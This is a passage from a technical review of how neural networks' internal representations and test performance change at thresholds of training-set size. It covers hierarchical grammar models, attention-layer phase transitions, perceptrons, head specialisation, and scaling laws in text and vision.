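The number of features v cancels out. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms and 3 levels, P* = 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about 0.02% of all inputs. If v is also 8, there are 512 routes to 64 strings, or 8 per string, so the signal is 1/√8, about 35%. Given a typical string, the probability of a particular class is then roughly 8% or 17%, instead of the average 12.5%.

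| Training examples | Examples per class and string | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 71% | 35% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| 16,384 | 32 | 18% | 35% |

The noise falls gradually, so 4,096 is only an approximate threshold. A clustering algorithm that compares the frequencies in all the classes at once needs roughly 1,450 examples here, fewer by a factor of about √n_c.

To connect counting with training, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that sees only one string of the input. They proved that the first training step changes the network's response to a string according to how often the string occurs with each class, so synonyms get the same response when there is enough data. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends the theory to a deep network trained one layer at a time. It proves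 that about m^L examples, times a factor that can include a fixed power of m, are enough. This supports the growth with the number of levels but doesn't establish the exact threshold.

### Test error and synonym sensitivity fall together

The main experiments used convolutional networks, not Transformers. Each filter covered exactly one string, so the architecture already matched the grammar. For each training-set size N, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained networks with one more layer than the grammar had levels. They defined the sample complexity as the smallest N at which test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, which is 8.75% with 8 classes.

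Test error stayed high and then fell steeply as the training set grew. The measured sample complexity closely followed n_c·m^L as the numbers of classes, synonyms and levels changed, so dividing N by P* lines up the drops from different versions of the task. Fully connected networks with enough layers gave similar results, but two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs to train on.

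To look inside the convolutional networks, the team measured

synonym sensitivity = mean squared change after exchanging synonyms / mean squared distance between two random inputs,

with both distances taken between a layer's activations. A value near 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the layer as much as replacing the whole input, and 0 means that the layer ignores the exchange. In the second layer, sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms also fell along an S-shaped curve as N grew. When the team divided N by P*, the curves for different numbers of synonyms and levels collapsed onto one another.

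For the 8-class example, they plotted test error together with each layer's sensitivity. The network became insensitive to the lowest-level synonyms from the second layer on, to the next level's synonyms from the third, and so on. These changes all happened at about the same N as the drop in test error. Classification has a single threshold because the lowest level is the hardest to learn. Once the network has grouped the lowest-level synonyms, it faces a task with two levels instead of three, which requires only 8 × 8² = 512 examples, fewer than the thousands it already has.

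This is strong evidence that representations and performance change together as the training set grows, because each N had its own network and the change appears in an early layer as well as in the answers. But the collapse shows only that the two thresholds grow in the same way. If sensitivity always fell at half the N at which error fell, both sets of curves would still line up. The combined plot rules out a large gap in the 8-class case, but the team didn't estimate the difference between the two steepest points.

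The collapse also suggests that the change is a crossover rather than a phase transition, which would get narrower as tasks grew. If the curves for tasks of increasing size coincide when training set size is divided by P*, the change keeps the same width on a logarithmic axis.

Two further experiments tested what the jump depends on. In the first, the team chose rules that made every string equally common in every class, which removed the signal but kept the hierarchy. Error stayed close to chance in most versions, even when the training set contained over 90% of all possible inputs. In the second, the team trained deep networks in a "lazy" regime, in which hidden features barely change from their random starting values. These networks lost their advantage and needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with input length. Feature learning therefore matters for the threshold, but lazy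 training blocks all of it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of grouping synonyms.

The threshold also depends on how well the architecture suits the data. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, scattered blank symbols among the informative ones, so that small shifts in position didn't affect the class. Test error fell at the same N at which networks became insensitive to synonyms and to small shifts. With s₀ blanks per informative symbol, sample complexity grew by a factor of about (s₀ + 1)² in convolutional networks and about (s₀ + 1)^L in networks with separate weights for each position.

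### Steps in a Transformer's test loss

When the task is to predict a missing symbol instead of a class, there are several thresholds instead of one. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained Transformers to predict the last symbol of a sequence from all the earlier ones.

The class label is equally far from every string at the bottom of the tree, but the last symbol is not. It has a close common ancestor with its neighbour and a more distant one with symbols further back. Each extra level between the two symbols and their common ancestor weakens their correlation by a factor of m. Sampling noise shrinks only as 1/√N, so detecting the weaker correlation takes m² times as much data. The threshold for level ℓ is

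P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

One experiment used v = 32, m = 8, and strings of two and three levels. The table gives each predicted threshold and the average number of symbols that could still be the last symbol when the network uses the corresponding amount of context.

| Earlier symbols used | Possible last symbols | Predicted training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | – |
| 1 | 8.7 | 340 |
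| 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million |

The Transformers had three attention layers and no MLPs. Their test loss, averaged over eight sets of rules and starting weights, fell in steps near the predicted training set sizes. Loss reflects partial improvement, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the steps. Cagnetta and Wyart describe the agreement as qualitative, and their additional tests of how the thresholds depend on m cover only the first two.

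Networks trained with only part of the context followed the full-context network's learning curve at first, then levelled off at the loss predicted for the symbols they were given. This is good evidence that each later step comes from using symbols further away.

### What changes inside

Cagnetta and Wyart measured hidden representations across training-set sizes in four-layer convolutional networks rather than the Transformers. They changed the inputs either by replacing a hidden symbol with a different one or by keeping the symbol and choosing a new synonym for it. If a layer represents the hidden symbol and nothing below it, only the first change should affect the layer.

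The ratio of a new synonym's effect to a new hidden symbol's effect fell from about 1 to about 0 near each predicted threshold. Deeper hidden symbols required more training data, and the drops occurred at about the same training-set sizes as the steps in test loss. The Transformer steps and the convolutional representations therefore fit the same account, but they come from different networks.

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) made a similar measurement in four-layer Transformers. At the first sharp drop in loss, the last layer responded only to the symbol next to the missing one. It then became sensitive to deeper hidden symbols one level at a time. After each stage, its sensitivity to the choice of synonym faded again.

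These Transformers received 128 new sequences at every training step, so the number of examples and the number of weight updates grew together. The results therefore show the order in which structure forms, but not how it depends on the amount of data alone. The measurement also comes from the last layer, which is closely tied to the answer.

The comparison of architectures also revises the thresholds for convolutional networks. These networks use the same weights at every position, so what they learn about synonyms in one place applies everywhere. Once they have learned the lowest synonyms, they need m times as much data for each further level, while a Transformer needs m² times as much. With m = 8, the Transformer needs 8 times as much data as the convolutional network at the third level and 64 times as much at the fourth. Networks with local connections but separate weights at each position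 matched the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then improved more slowly, as Transformers do. Weight sharing therefore probably explains the difference.

The revision weakens the earlier evidence for the exact sizes of the thresholds. In Cagnetta and Wyart's measurements of convolutional networks, v was 16 and m was 4, so their formula puts the third threshold at about 22,000 examples, while the 2025 formula puts it at about 5,500. The evidence supports the order of the levels well, but a visual match on a logarithmic axis is too loose to confirm the exact sizes.

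### Smaller datasets reach fewer attention patterns

In a different task, data size also limits what forms inside a Transformer. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. A separate matrix determines how each group affects the next token, and the matrices differ in size, so some groups matter more than others.

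In a Transformer with one layer and three attention heads, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group early in training. One head later moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended mainly to a different group. Networks trained on smaller datasets went through fewer of these stages. With 600 training samples, the network concentrated its attention on the two most important groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to overfit.

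This connects dataset size with an internal structure in an actual Transformer. But much of the comparison between dataset sizes uses the networks' predictions, so it doesn't show exactly where the attention changes relative to the loss. The mathematical theory covers a simplified regression task with unlimited data and can't predict the dataset sizes at which stages disappear.

This task also has no hierarchy. The stages follow the order of importance that the experimenters chose, and they become less distinct as the differences in importance shrink. When all three groups mattered equally, the network learned one pattern first and then the other two together. Separate steps therefore require parts of the task to differ enough in how easy they are to detect.

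### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate data by learning to remove noise from corrupted examples. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on different amounts of data from the random hierarchy model. They used a convolutional U-Net, which compresses its input in stages and then expands it again. The researchers then generated 1,024 new sequences from each trained network and measured the share that obeyed the rules at each level.

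Models trained on intermediate amounts of data produced sequences with correct short strings that didn't fit together at higher levels. The number of examples needed for level ℓ grew as about m^(ℓ+1), so each level took m times as much data as the one below. As the training set grew, the hidden representations also became insensitive to synonyms at higher levels.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) adds that the number of training steps needed to learn each level grows in proportion to that level's data threshold, so a short run can miss the highest levels even with enough data.

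### How many thresholds can make a smooth curve

A learning curve with many thresholds can look smooth if each threshold affects only a small part of total performance. In the random hierarchy model, this can happen in two ways.

The first comes from the levels themselves. In Cagnetta and Wyart's three-level example, each new level eventually cuts the remaining avoidable loss to about a quarter, because m/v is 8/32. It also takes 64 times as much data as the previous level. A curve that falls to a quarter for every 64-fold increase in data has an average slope of

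avoidable loss ∝ N^(−1/3),

since 64^(−1/3) = 1/4. With only three widely spaced levels the steps remain visible, and the power law describes just the overall trend. Cagnetta and Wyart argue that this reconciles sudden gains in particular skills with steady improvement overall.

The other way is for some rules to be much rarer than others. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules at one level unequal probabilities, with the k-th most common rule having a probability f_k proportional to 1/k^(1+a). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. If the unequal rules are at the bottom level, each has its own threshold,

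P_k = v · m^(L−1) / f_k,

so a rule that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. An input counts as solved once the network has learned the rules behind all its strings.

In one set of experiments, v and m were both 25 and each input had two strings. With a = 1, the formula gives:

| Training examples (approximate) | Rules learned per feature | Predicted test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 61% |
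| 4,000 | 2 | 39% |
| 9,000 | 3 | 28% |
| 25,000 | 5 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 7% |
| 630,000 | 25 | 0% |

If all 25 rules were equally common, the error would fall steeply near 15,600 examples, where they would all cross their threshold. With unequal rules, the fall is spread over a more than 600-fold range of training set sizes. Each rule still has a threshold, but only the most common one has much effect on the average error by itself. Measured curves from convolutional networks agreed well with these predictions, including the eventual decline in error as N^(−a/(1+a)).

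Unequal rules had less effect on Transformers predicting the last symbol. These rules changed the local shape of the learning curve, but its overall slope still depended on the hierarchy.

A smooth average is therefore compatible with abrupt changes in individual skills, but it isn't evidence for them, because other theories produce power laws without any hierarchy. In one such theory, the network just memorises items of unequal frequency. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to plot performance separately for each level or rule. A change in how the network represents a rare rule might also affect too few inputs to show up in an average over the whole test set.

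### How well the model fits real language

Real language violates most of the model's assumptions. Sentences have trees of different shapes, while every input in the model has a tree of the same shape. Some rules are far more common than others. The model allows each string only one meaning, but words are often ambiguous. For example, "saw" can be a tool or a past-tense verb. The choice of a synonym can also depend on the surrounding text, which the model's rules ignore.

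Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the sharp steps to the fixed tree, the equal probabilities and the lack of ambiguity, so their theory doesn't predict visible steps on ordinary text. They also note that networks don't consistently prefer a hierarchical solution when a simpler one also fits the data. More generally, they predict that a small training set limits how far back a network can use context, because sampling noise hides the correlations between distant symbols.

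This was tested with Transformers trained on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Correlations between characters fell with distance t as about t^(−1.4). Sampling noise falls with training set size N as N^(−1/2), so the data needed to detect a correlation should grow as t^2.8. Doubling the distance should therefore take about seven times as much data. Networks with short context windows stopped improving at training set sizes that fit this rule, and Wikipedia articles gave a similar result.

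In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger units of text and more modern Transformers, training a separate model for each dataset size. They measured how well each model predicted the next token from the previous n tokens. On simple children's stories, correlations fell roughly as n^(−0.88), so doubling n should take about 3.4 times as much data. After they rescaled dataset size by this rule and adjusted the loss for how predictable the text was at each n, the curves for different context lengths nearly coincided. The overall loss fell smoothly, as a power of dataset size.

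This result supports the idea that each context length in real text has its own data scale. It doesn't show that performance jumps at any of these scales, since gradual curves can also coincide after rescaling. Even with the largest training sets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, so the test covers a few sentences at most. Detectable correlations between pairs of tokens also can't set a universal limit on performance, because convolutional networks trained on hierarchical data do better than it allows.

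These text experiments measured loss and correlations, not hidden representations. No one has yet tested whether a language model becomes insensitive to swaps between interchangeable phrases at the same training-set size where it starts to use those phrases. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues suggested measuring how language models respond to exchanged synonyms. Doing this in separately trained models, with phrases grouped by length and frequency, would directly test the theory's account of representations.

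## An attention layer switches from position to meaning

In the hierarchical experiments, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues had to measure both the internal change and the drop in error on trained networks. For some very simple networks, physicists can calculate both. They let the number of training examples n and the dimension d of the data grow without limit while keeping the ratio α = n/d fixed. Chance differences between training sets then average out, and a threshold occurs at an exact value of α.

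### A jump in the simplest network

The method is older than the Transformer. A perceptron multiplies d inputs by d weights, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron, whose weights are all +1 or −1, labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same kind must infer those weights from n examples. Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the student's test error drops abruptly to zero at a certain ratio α = n/d, and *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reports the same kind of drop. The critical ratio is about 1.249, or 1,249 examples for d = 1,000. The early calculations were not rigorous, but Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved them correct in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017).

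A counting argument explains the jump. There are 2^d possible weight vectors, and each example rules out those that give the wrong label. For normally distributed inputs, a vector that differs from the teacher in just one weight gets about

2α√d / π

training examples wrong, which is 25 for d = 1,000 and α = 1.25. The vectors most like the teacher are therefore very unlikely to survive. The last wrong vectors to disappear are quite different from the teacher, so the error drops from a substantial value straight to zero.

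*Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* calculates the average number of wrong vectors that fit every example. This number grows exponentially with d when α is at most 1.448 and shrinks towards zero when α is higher. The calculation also implies that the last wrong vectors to be ruled out as α rises differ from the teacher in about 15% of their weights and mislabel about a quarter of new inputs. The figure of 1.448 is higher than the true threshold because enormous numbers of wrong vectors fit a few unusual training sets, which raises the average. An earlier proof in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* required α = 2.082.

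If the weights can take any value, a student can be slightly wrong and still fit every example, so the error usually falls smoothly. Barbier and colleagues found a smooth decline when some of the teacher's weights were zero and the rest were normally distributed. But Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated that the error in a type of two-layer network drops discontinuously with continuous weights as well as binary ones.

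Having enough data to determine the answer doesn't guarantee that an efficient algorithm can find it. For the binary perceptron, the examples determine the teacher's weights above α ≈ 1.249, but the best efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues knew of recovers them only above α ≈ 1.493.

### A teacher that uses both content and position

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, applied this approach to an attention layer. Each input is a "sentence" of two tokens, x₁ and x₂, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of the two. Its weights come from the matrix

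T = (1 − ω) · softmax(h\*h\*ᵀ) + ωA,

which has two parts:

- **Content.** The teacher has a hidden vector q\* and computes one number for each token, h\*ᵢ = xᵢ·q\*/√d. The score between tokens i and j is h\*ᵢh\*ⱼ, and the softmax turns each token's scores into attention weights. If the two numbers are 1 and −1, each token gives itself 88% of the weight. If both are 1, the weights are equal.
- **Position.** A is a fixed matrix that gives each token 60% of its own weight and 40% of the other's, whatever the tokens contain.

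The number ω sets the mixture. At ω = 0 the teacher uses only content, and at ω = 1 only position.

The student is an attention layer with a single trainable vector q. Its weights are "tied" because q serves for both queries and keys, and "low-rank" because one vector takes the place of a full matrix. The student also adds a fixed positional encoding to each token, p for the first and −p for the second:

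h₁ = (x₁ + p)·q/√d, h₂ = (x₂ − p)·q/√d.

Its attention weights are softmax(hhᵀ). Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, plus a penalty on the length of q.

Two numbers describe what the student has learned. The overlap θ is the covariance between the student's number h for a token and the teacher's number h\*, so it measures how well q matches q\*. The overlap m is the average of h₁ and measures how far q points along the positional encoding. For example, if m is 0.45 and the tokens' content has no effect, then h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = −0.45 in every sentence. The softmax then gives weights of 60% and 40%, as in A.

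### Two minima trade places

The training loss has two important minima, a positional one where m is above zero and θ is zero, and a semantic one where θ is above zero and m is zero. Cui and colleagues solved their equations numerically and compared the training loss at the two minima. Over a wide range of ω, the positional minimum has the lower loss below a critical ratio α_c, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it.

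An intuitive reason is that position is easy to learn but accounts for only part of the teacher's behaviour. The student is given p from the start and only has to learn how strongly to use it. Using p reproduces A and also part of the content term, because content-based attention on average gives more weight to the token itself than to other tokens. To use content properly, the student must estimate the direction of q\* in d dimensions, and with few examples per dimension that estimate is mostly noise.

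More examples improve that estimate, but they don't help a positional student follow how the teacher's weights change from one sentence to the next, so the semantic minimum eventually fits better. A larger ω weakens the content term and generally raises α_c.

Cui and colleagues illustrate the switch with ω = 0.3. They trained students with d = 1,000 by gradient descent for 5,000 passes through the data and averaged the results over 24 runs. As α passed α_c, the lowest minimum changed from m > 0 and θ = 0 to m = 0 and θ > 0, and test error dropped noticeably. The trained networks agreed well with the calculated curves. Separately, at α = 1.5, the overlaps at each minimum varied less between runs as they increased d from 10 to 500.

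At α_c, the two minima have the same training loss but different test errors. The lowest training loss therefore changes continuously, while the test error of the best-fitting student can jump.

### One threshold for the mechanism and the error

This is the clearest case in which an internal change and a performance change share a threshold. When a different minimum becomes the lowest, θ, m and the test error change together, so there is no need to fit separate curves or explain a gap between two estimated thresholds. The overlaps also describe the student's weights, whereas class separation in a last layer is close to a restatement of accuracy. The theory gives the test error as a function of these overlaps and the length of q, so the link is more than a correlation.

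This evidence is too narrow to support a general claim about representations, though. Cui and colleagues built a teacher with two mechanisms and a student that could imitate either. The overlaps measure which mechanism the student's attention uses, but the experiment didn't measure how hidden vectors for different classes are arranged.

The answer also depends on what counts as good performance. Cui and colleagues compared the student with a purely positional model whose only trainable parameters are the four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix. In the limit, this model always has enough data to learn the teacher's average attention weights, so its test error doesn't depend on α. For ω = 0.3, it beats the student below α_c. The student overtakes it only above a second threshold, α_l, which was at least as high as α_c in every setting they tried. When α_l is higher than α_c, a student trained between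 the two thresholds already uses content but still does worse than the positional model. A researcher who looked only at which model had the lower test error would conclude that performance changed after the mechanism did.

### Random starts may miss the lowest minimum

The theory describes the lowest minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. In the main experiments, Cui and colleagues started q at the positional encoding to reach the positional minimum, and at q\*, the answer the student is supposed to find, to reach the semantic one.

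They also trained students from random starts at α = 2 with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With d = 100, runs could reach either minimum. At larger d, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither. An ordinary sweep over training-set size might therefore show a blurred or delayed switch, or none at all.

The derivation also assumes that a certain algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues did not prove. They found no third minimum with an even lower loss, but they can't rule one out.

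The switch still occurred when some of the simplifications were relaxed by correlating the two tokens, giving queries and keys separate weights, or giving the student a trainable value matrix. Correlated tokens and separate weights both raised the threshold. But these experiments also used informed starts, so they test whether the minimum with the lower loss still changes, not whether ordinary training would find these minima.

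### Two ways to count letters

A network's mechanism can change without improving its performance. In a second task, Cui and colleagues trained a small Transformer to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that A B B C A B becomes 2 3 3 1 2 3. The sequences they used were 15 letters long, with letters from a 15-letter alphabet. The network had one attention layer followed by a conventional layer with learned weights.

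Cui and colleagues trained one version of the network with the positional part of its weights frozen at zero and another with the semantic part frozen at zero, using 35,000 examples each. In the semantic version, identical letters attended strongly to each other. In the positional version, the attention pattern was almost the same for every input, and the later layer did the counting. Both scored close to 100% on new sequences. When they unfroze the weights and continued training, each network kept its original method.

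If the lowest minimum switched from one of these solutions to the other as the training set grew, the network's internals would change completely without changing its accuracy. The experiment used only one training-set size, so it can't show whether this happens. But it does show why the attention layer's shared threshold is not a general rule, since the semantic solution predicts better in the attention layer's task, while the two solutions here predict equally well.

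### Thresholds in deeper attention networks

Later work has extended the theory to more layers and other tasks. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer attention network that learns from a teacher of the same design. It calculates the best possible performance of a learner that knows the design but not the weights. Below α ≈ 0.14, this learner can learn nothing about either layer. Above that value it begins to recover the second layer's weights, and above α ≈ 0.79 the first layer's as well. For d = 1,000, these thresholds are about 140 and 790 examples.

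Test error falls after each threshold, so each internal change separately improves performance. With three layers, the last layer again became learnable first, and the other two appeared to share a threshold. These thresholds apply to an ideal learner and to the algorithm that matches it. When Troiani and colleagues trained the two-layer network by ordinary gradient descent, they used α = 15, far above both thresholds, and tracked its progress during training. They did not check whether gradient descent has the same data thresholds.

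*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for actual training. The student in its model has a full d × d attention matrix and starts with no overlap with the teacher. At the learning rates the theorem covers, stochastic gradient descent can't reach even weak overlap with the teacher if the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d² log d, however large the multiple. For d = 1,000, d² log d is about 7 million, while the matrix has only 1 million entries.

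Other theories use a task called single-location regression, in which one token in a sequence determines the answer and the network has to find it. *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can solve the task, but it assumes unlimited data, so its result has no threshold in N. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact test error for limited data, but uses it to compare types of attention rather than to locate a jump. Its main finding is that softmax attention consistently beats linear attention, which omits the softmax.

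### Learning to copy the previous token

The softmax can also determine whether a change is abrupt. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at each position. Induction heads depend on an earlier layer doing this. The paper describes the attention pattern by two amounts, how much the layer attends to all tokens equally and how much it attends to the previous token.

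With softmax attention, the layer attended almost equally to all tokens until the training set reached about 300 sequences. At that point, the amount of copying jumped and the loss fell abruptly. As in Cui and colleagues' model, the calculation gives two separate minima, and which one is lower changes as the training set grows. Here, however, every softmax network trained with Adam reached the predicted minimum. This is stronger evidence that a shared jump can occur in practice, though the network is still very small.

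Linear attention, by contrast, ignored the sequence at first, and by 100 examples it was attending equally to every token. The copying pattern appeared at around 300 sequences and gradually sharpened as the loss slowly decreased. Lavie and colleagues classify the first change as a continuous phase transition and the second as a crossover. For linear attention, they report only the runs that reached the lowest minimum.

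The difference arises because softmax weights always sum to one. Even an untrained softmax layer averages the tokens, so copying has to compete with this averaging, whereas a linear layer can start with no attention and increase it continuously. The theory predicts that the softmax threshold grows with sequence length L roughly as L ln² L. It assumes very wide networks and a strong penalty on the weights. Lavie and colleagues have not yet extended it to two layers that form a complete induction head.

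### When attention heads specialise

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found sharp thresholds that training can reach from ordinary random starts. They used a version of single-location regression with two attention heads and ten tokens. The token the model must find contains two hidden signals. One always points the same way, and the other reverses direction at random from sequence to sequence. Two identical heads can detect the constant signal, but to use the reversing one, the heads must differ, with each responding to one of its two directions.

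When α exceeds a critical value, the two heads stop doing the same thing and specialise, and the test error falls. Catteau and colleagues trained networks with d = 2,000, starting from random weights that had no overlap with the hidden signals, and the results matched the predicted lowest minimum.

But neither the specialisation nor the error jumps. The old solution becomes unstable at the threshold, and the difference between the heads grows continuously from zero. In the standard theory of such transitions, an overlap grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold. The error can't depend on which head takes which direction, so it should change in proportion to the square of the overlap, and therefore in proportion to the distance itself:

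overlap ∝ √(α − α_c), fall in error ∝ α − α_c.

Going from 1% to 4% past the threshold would double the overlap but quadruple the improvement in error. The overlap rises most steeply right at α_c, while the error curve only bends there. Comparing the steepest points on the two curves, as suggested earlier for locating a change, could therefore make the internal change seem to come first even though both begin at the same α.

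With a weak penalty on the weights, an internal change does come before the gain in performance. The two heads begin to differ at one threshold but learn the reversing signal only at a higher one. Between the two thresholds, they differ because each has fitted chance patterns in the training set. This early change would appear in a measure of how different the heads are, but not in a measure of their overlap with the signal.

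When several signals have different strengths, the heads learn them one at a time, the strongest first, and each signal has its own threshold. Yüksel and colleagues' experiment used a task with three groups of earlier tokens. Catteau and colleagues also retrained Transformers on this task, using fixed datasets of increasing size. Networks trained until they converged used more of the groups as the dataset grew, so the stages don't arise only because training stopped too early.

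### The same comparison in a small language model

Catteau and colleagues also looked for specialised heads in a real language model. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers with eight heads each, to fill in masked words in text from books and Wikipedia. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with five seeds per size.

The researchers measured specialisation on 1,000 newspaper sentences with known grammatical structure. For each word, they checked whether a head attended most strongly to the word that word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for a subject. The score is the share of words for which the best single head did this. This score rose sharply over a limited range of training-set sizes, and the validation loss changed abruptly over the same range. The four most common grammatical relations also appeared to share a critical training-set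 size.

The measurements come from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Models trained on little data overfit early, so their best checkpoint comes earlier in training, which could by itself lower the grammar score. However, in training curves for 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, the grammar score rose abruptly only when the dataset was large enough. The critical size still depends somewhat on the learning rate. Every model had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems.

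## Text and images: whether jumps survive outside synthetic tasks

BERT-Small's abrupt improvement is unusual. In most experiments on natural text and images, performance improves gradually as the training set grows, even when similar networks improve suddenly on an artificial task.

### Classifying reviews

Zhu and colleagues directly compared a synthetic task with real text by training one-layer Transformers from scratch on addition modulo 113 and on classifying reviews as positive or negative. The full training sets contained 9,576 sums, 21,072 film reviews from IMDB and 352,232 business reviews from Yelp. For each task, they trained on random subsets of different sizes and recorded the accuracy and the number of steps needed to reach it.

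The threshold for addition lies between 1,500 and 2,000 examples. Near that threshold, a network fitted its training set within 500 steps but took about 3,500 to get the test sums right. With more data, it also generalised within about 500 steps.

To make the review classifiers grok, Zhu and colleagues multiplied all the initial weights by ten and used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 1. A network trained on IMDB reviews then fitted its training set by about step 20,000, but its test accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. After roughly 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%.

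The settings account for much of this delay. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone shrinks every weight by a fraction 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per step. Undoing a tenfold enlargement at that rate takes

ln 10 / 0.00001 ≈ 230,000 steps.

The late jump therefore doesn't show that film reviews naturally produce grokking.

Accuracy on IMDB changed much less abruptly as the training set grew than over training time. It rose gradually from about 67% on small fractions of the data to about 80%. Beyond the threshold, the number of steps needed to generalise stayed near 400,000, whereas on addition it had fallen sevenfold.

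The Yelp curve was even flatter. Cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. But a tenth of the Yelp set is about 35,000 reviews, more than the whole IMDB set, so any threshold may lie at a smaller size. On a fourth task, a set of 6,500 biomedical questions, networks also moved from slow to fast generalisation as the data grew, though their accuracy fluctuated during training.

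Zhu and colleagues offer two untested explanations for the smoother review curves: larger datasets contain more correlations to learn, and language needs messier representations than addition. Dataset size is a weak explanation for IMDB, whose full training set is only about twice as large as the one for addition. The second explanation remains a guess because they didn't compare hidden representations across training-set sizes.

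### Larger models and the amount of data

Zhu and colleagues then varied the size of the network on IMDB. They increased the length of the hidden vectors from 16 to 256 in steps of 16 and trained on 10% to 100% of the reviews in steps of 10%. Wider networks needed a larger fraction of the data to pass 80% accuracy, and so did deeper networks, which had up to six layers.

On Chang and colleagues' two-hop task, by contrast, the data requirement grew with the number of symbols at about the same rate when the network had 20 times as many parameters. The two results are compatible, because a larger network could need twice as many examples at every problem size and still show the same growth rate. IMDB has only one problem size, so there is no growth rate to compare.

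Results from language modelling are harder to reconcile with the IMDB result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger Transformers reach a given loss with fewer training tokens. They also found that a model with eight times as many parameters needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. So a larger model can match a smaller one with less data and still need more data to reach its own best performance.

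That distinction doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Zhu and colleagues also compared networks at a fixed score. Differences in training may explain the rest. Kaplan and colleagues stopped training early when data was limited, before overfitting could raise the test loss, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained far past memorisation, with enlarged weights and little regularisation. Zhu and colleagues suggest their result may be specific to this setup and to learning a single difficult task.

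### Power laws in language modelling

For large models trained on limited data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the test loss with

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095,

where D is the number of training tokens. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Over that range, the formula gives a fall in loss from about 4.0 to 2.1. Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 6%, with no jump anywhere. The 2026 experiments on children's stories also found a smooth power law.

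A single power law can miss a short steep stretch, especially if the tested sizes are far apart. A more flexible formula allows the slope to change:

L = c · N^(−a) · [1 + (N/N_b)^(1/w)]^(−w(b − a)).

Loss falls as N^(−a) well below the break at N_b and as N^(−b) well above it. The width w determines how gradual the change is. A jump needs two breaks, one where the curve steepens and one where it levels off. The full formula then has eight adjustable numbers, c and a plus three for each break. It could therefore fit a sweep over eight training-set sizes almost perfectly without providing real evidence of a jump.

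Kaplan and colleagues' smallest dataset had 22 million tokens, so their smooth power law doesn't rule out a jump with less data. BERT-Small's abrupt change occurred within a range of training sets from about 0.13 to 7.7 million tokens. The two curves can't simply be joined, however, because the models and training objectives differ.

### Vision Transformers trained on 1,000 to 100,000 images

Five bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology provide a comparable set of learning curves for images. Each project trained a small vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The networks had 5 to 6 million parameters and were trained from random weights on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They did not see the class labels during this training.

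The training sets doubled from 1,000 to 64,000 images, with a final set of 100,000, and each set contained all the smaller ones. The projects differed mainly in the training objective:

- Plotnikov (2026), in *Reducing Data in Visual AI*, used I-JEPA, in which the network predicts its own representation of hidden parts of an image.
- Margulis (2026), in *Reducing Data for Vision Foundation Models*, used DINO, in which one network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same image.
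- Terziev (2026), in *Reducing data in visual AI*, used a masked autoencoder, which fills in the pixels of missing patches.
- Olerinskiy (2026), in *How Does the Downstream Accuracy of Barlow Twins Scale with Pre-training Set*, used Barlow Twins, which makes the features of two altered versions of an image agree while keeping different features uncorrelated.
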